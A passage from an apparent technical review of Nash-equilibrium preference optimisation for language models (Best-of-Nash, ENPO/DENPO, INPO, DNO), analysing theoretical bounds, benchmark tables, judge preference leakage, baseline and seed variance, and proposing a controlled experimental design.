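Their theorem bounds the worst case over all possible answers, not just the sampled ones. Let ε be the preference model's typical (root-mean-square) error on pairs of answers from the reference model, and let C be one divided by the probability of the reference model's rarest answer. If N is at least 4C log(2/ε), then

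$$\text{duality gap} \le 3\,\varepsilon\, C$$

In the three-answer example, C is 10. With ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 212 samples and guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.15, since exploitability is half the duality gap. Once ε reaches about 0.033, the bound on the duality gap reaches 1 and is uninformative. If the rarest answer had a probability of one in a million, ε would have to be below 0.0000004 for the bound to be useful. Any particular long answer is far less likely than that, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a language model. Hosseini and colleagues also construct games in which no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, so poor coverage and an inaccurate judge are real obstacles, not just weaknesses of the proof.

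In the experiments, a DeepSeek model compared each method's answers with one reference answer per prompt, on 100 prompts from each dataset. This comparison doesn't measure worst-case win rates.

| Dataset | Unaligned model | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

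The middle method picks the sampled answer with the highest average win rate against the other samples, without computing an equilibrium. It does nearly as well, and with 100 prompts the differences of 0.9 to 3.1 points could easily be noise.

Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of the sets of 64 answers they checked, the answer with the highest average also beat every other answer. In those sets, that answer was the equilibrium on its own, which helps explain the similarity. A cycle among the best answers could therefore have affected at most about a quarter of the sets. This suggests that, at least with that judge, using the equilibrium often adds little once a model has written its candidates.

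### ENPO and the parts of the game nobody has sampled

The difficulty of finding a rare winning answer also affects training. Nan and colleagues prove this for INPO, the self-play method with a KL penalty. In a game they construct, INPO's duality gap stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1 − δ until the number of comparisons exceeds

$$\frac{\delta}{4}\, e^{1/(4\tau)}$$

For δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, this is about 1.8 billion comparisons. At τ = 0.1 it is less than one, so the result matters only for weak penalties.

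Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), looks for answers that could expose the policy. In each round, it trains a new policy π_t on the pairs collected so far, with an extra term that keeps π_t close to the previous policy. It then chooses an explorer π̃, which will write one answer in each new pair. For any alternative policy π, let d(y) = log(π_t(y)/π(y)) measure how much the two policies disagree about answer y. ENPO picks the explorer and the alternative that together maximise

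$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{t-1}}[d(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde\pi}[d(y)]\big)^2}{\lambda + \sum_{s} \operatorname{avg}_s \big(d(y) - d(y')\big)^2}$$

The sum is over earlier rounds s, with an average over the pairs from each round, and λ is a constant. The ratio is large when the two policies are similar on the existing pairs but differ on the explorer's answers. A challenger that relied on such answers could beat π_t without any evidence of this in the existing data.

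Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret, its total shortfall over T rounds, grows roughly as √T, so the average per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The bound no longer contains an exponential in 1/τ. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly all the exact updates.

ENPO also needs many comparisons. Under the theorem's schedule, the number per round grows with the cube of the round number, so 100 rounds need about 26 million in total. ENPO returns either the mixture of all its policies or the single policy with the smallest duality gap, but nobody can compute that gap for a language model. The regret of a variant called BENPO grows only with log T, but BENPO has to solve a full game in every round.

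DENPO, a lighter version for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with a simple approximation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three rounds, and every setting was repeated three times. The table gives means and standard deviations across those runs.

| Step size, relative to default | AlpacaEval 2 (LC): INPO | AlpacaEval 2 (LC): DENPO | Arena-Hard: INPO | Arena-Hard: DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
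| 1 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| 2 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 2.2 |
| 4 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| 8 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

DENPO clearly tolerates large steps better than INPO. It has no advantage at the default step size, but its best setting beats INPO's best by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Exploration may not be the cause, because the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one could also make large steps safe, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. Nan and colleagues didn't measure exploitability on the language model, so it is unknown whether DENPO's policies are harder to beat in the worst case.

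### What else changed along with the opponent

When a paper introduces a new opponent and reports a higher AlpacaEval score, crediting the opponent with the gain requires four assumptions, each of which has failed in a documented case: that nothing else changed, that the evaluation judge had no part in training, that the result doesn't depend on the baseline, and that the gap is larger than the noise between runs.

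In the DENPO experiment, DENPO and INPO differed in more than their choice of opponent. INPO drew eight answers per prompt and kept the 70% of pairs with the largest difference in reward. DENPO drew two training answers and four comparison answers per prompt, used every prompt, and updated an adversary as well as the policy. The methods also used different losses, and DENPO's best setting had a quarter of the KL penalty in INPO's default setting. Nan and colleagues tried the same range of step sizes for both methods, which is more tuning than many baselines get, but the experiment compares whole methods and doesn't isolate the effect of opponent choice.

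Ahmed and colleagues replaced Nash-MD's mixture opponent with a trained one, but they also trained an adversary that distorts the judge's probabilities. Their gains over Nash-MD could come from either change.

Unequal tuning can affect results as much as a change in method. In the DNO re-implementation, SPPO and online DPO were tuned only by choosing between two learning rates. They scored 31.3% and 29.9%, below the untrained model's 31.7%, although SPPO made large gains in its original experiments. Tsai and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusions about either method, but less careful researchers could have presented these figures as evidence that they had beaten self-play.

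### Judges that also teach

The main DNO runs used GPT-4o as the teacher, the judge and one of the two baselines. A policy can score well in such a test by becoming more like GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues (2026), whom Tsai and colleagues cite, measured preference leakage, which is how much judges favour students trained on data from related models. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge itself generated the training data, and about 3% to 9% when the judge and the generator came from the same model family. These figures come from other experiments and can't simply be subtracted from DNO's gains, but they are large compared with the few points that separate most self-play methods.

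Changing the model that rates the training answers only partly tests for favouritism, because GPT-4o was still the final judge in every case. Llama's gain against GPT-4o was 13.6 points with GPT-4o as the rater and 8.4 points with Llama 3.1 70B. The gap could reflect favouritism or better ratings from GPT-4o. For Mistral, a rater outside the GPT family preserved 82% of the gain, so favouritism towards GPT-4o's ratings probably doesn't explain most of that gain.

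Outside judges are a better test, but they can disagree considerably. Ahmed and colleagues trained with PairRM and evaluated with three language models not used in training. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the robust policy's summary to the Nash-MD model's on 1,000 prompts. The radius is how much error in PairRM's probabilities the training allowed for.

| Radius in training | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
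|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five of the six results favour the robust policy, which is fairly good evidence that it improved. But the estimated benefit ranges from zero to 23 points, and the better radius depends on the judge. With only one judge, Ahmed and colleagues could have reached a confident conclusion in either direction.

### One rival as the yardstick

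Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even when the judge and prompts stay the same. In the DNO re-implementation, one round of DNO scored 2.0 points higher than offline DPO when both were compared with GPT-4o, but 5.0 points lower when both were compared with an older model, GPT-4-0613. GPT-4o was the judge both times, and the scores were length-controlled.

This reversal can happen even when the judge's preferences contain no cycle. Two policies may do well on different prompts, and a stronger baseline changes which prompts are close. The length adjustment also depends on the baseline's answers.

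A single rival has more influence when results against it also determine which models reach the final comparison, as in the XSum experiment by Calandriello and colleagues. Five penalty settings and a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000 gave up to 75 candidates for online IPO. IPO-MD also had two mixture weights, which doubled the maximum to 150.

The final comparison used new seeds and different prompts, so lucky scores in the search shouldn't have inflated the results. But selection by win rate over the reference model could still favour policies that were good at beating that particular model. In the three-answer example, it would prefer the always-C policy to the even mixture, which no rival can exploit.

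### Differences between identical runs

The standard deviations from Nan and colleagues give a rare estimate of how much a score changes when researchers repeat the training. Across their nine trained settings and two AlpacaEval judges, the standard deviation ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points, with a median of about 1.5. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three runs.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. An experimenter would need about nine runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Many reported gaps between self-play methods are in this range and come from one run per method.

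AlpacaEval's error figures don't cover this variation. The error of nearly 2 points for the raw win rate reflects only the limited number of prompts. For the length-controlled rate, Tsai and colleagues got errors of at most 0.26 points from the software, but these reflect only the fit of the length adjustment. Treating them as the full uncertainty would make almost every difference look statistically significant.

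### A comparison that would isolate the opponent

The loss in *EGPO* is a good starting point, because it keeps the training answers separate from the opponent's. An experimenter could change the opponent and leave everything else alone. The opponents could be the current policy, a mixture of past policies, the geometric mixture, a policy one update ahead and the fixed reference model. A fair test would then need the following:

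- Every run uses the same starting model, anchor, penalty, prompts and rule for sampling training answers.
- Every opponent gets the same number of judgements and policy updates. The experimenter reports the extra cost of running a second model or taking a trial step, and repeats the main comparison with equal total compute.
- Every opponent gets the same number of tuning trials. The experimenter selects settings on separate prompts by the lowest win rate against a varied panel of rivals, rather than by the win rate against one.
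- About nine seeds per opponent show whether a difference of 2 points is real.
- The final evaluation uses several rivals and several judges from model families that had no part in training.
- At least two exploiters train against each final policy, from different starting models and with a weak penalty. Fresh prompts and an outside judge check their wins.

The exploiters also need to be tested. Timbers and colleagues tried theirs on simple players whose exploitability they already knew. For a language model, the experimenter could train a policy to have a known weakness, such as giving an answer that loses to a known rival answer, and check that the exploiter finds it. If it doesn't, its failure against other policies is little evidence that they are hard to exploit.

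The experimenter should also run each experiment with two training judges, one with strong cycles built in and one that follows Bradley–Terry. An ordinary judge may produce too few cycles for a clear result. Ahmed and colleagues found cycles in only 1.4% of triples when PairRM compared real model outputs. If an opponent helps because it copes with cycles, its advantage should be larger with the cyclic judge. If the advantage is the same with both, a stronger training signal or steadier optimisation is a more likely cause.

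With five opponents, nine seeds and two judges, this design needs 90 training runs and at least 180 exploiters, so it is more realistic to start with a small model and short answers.
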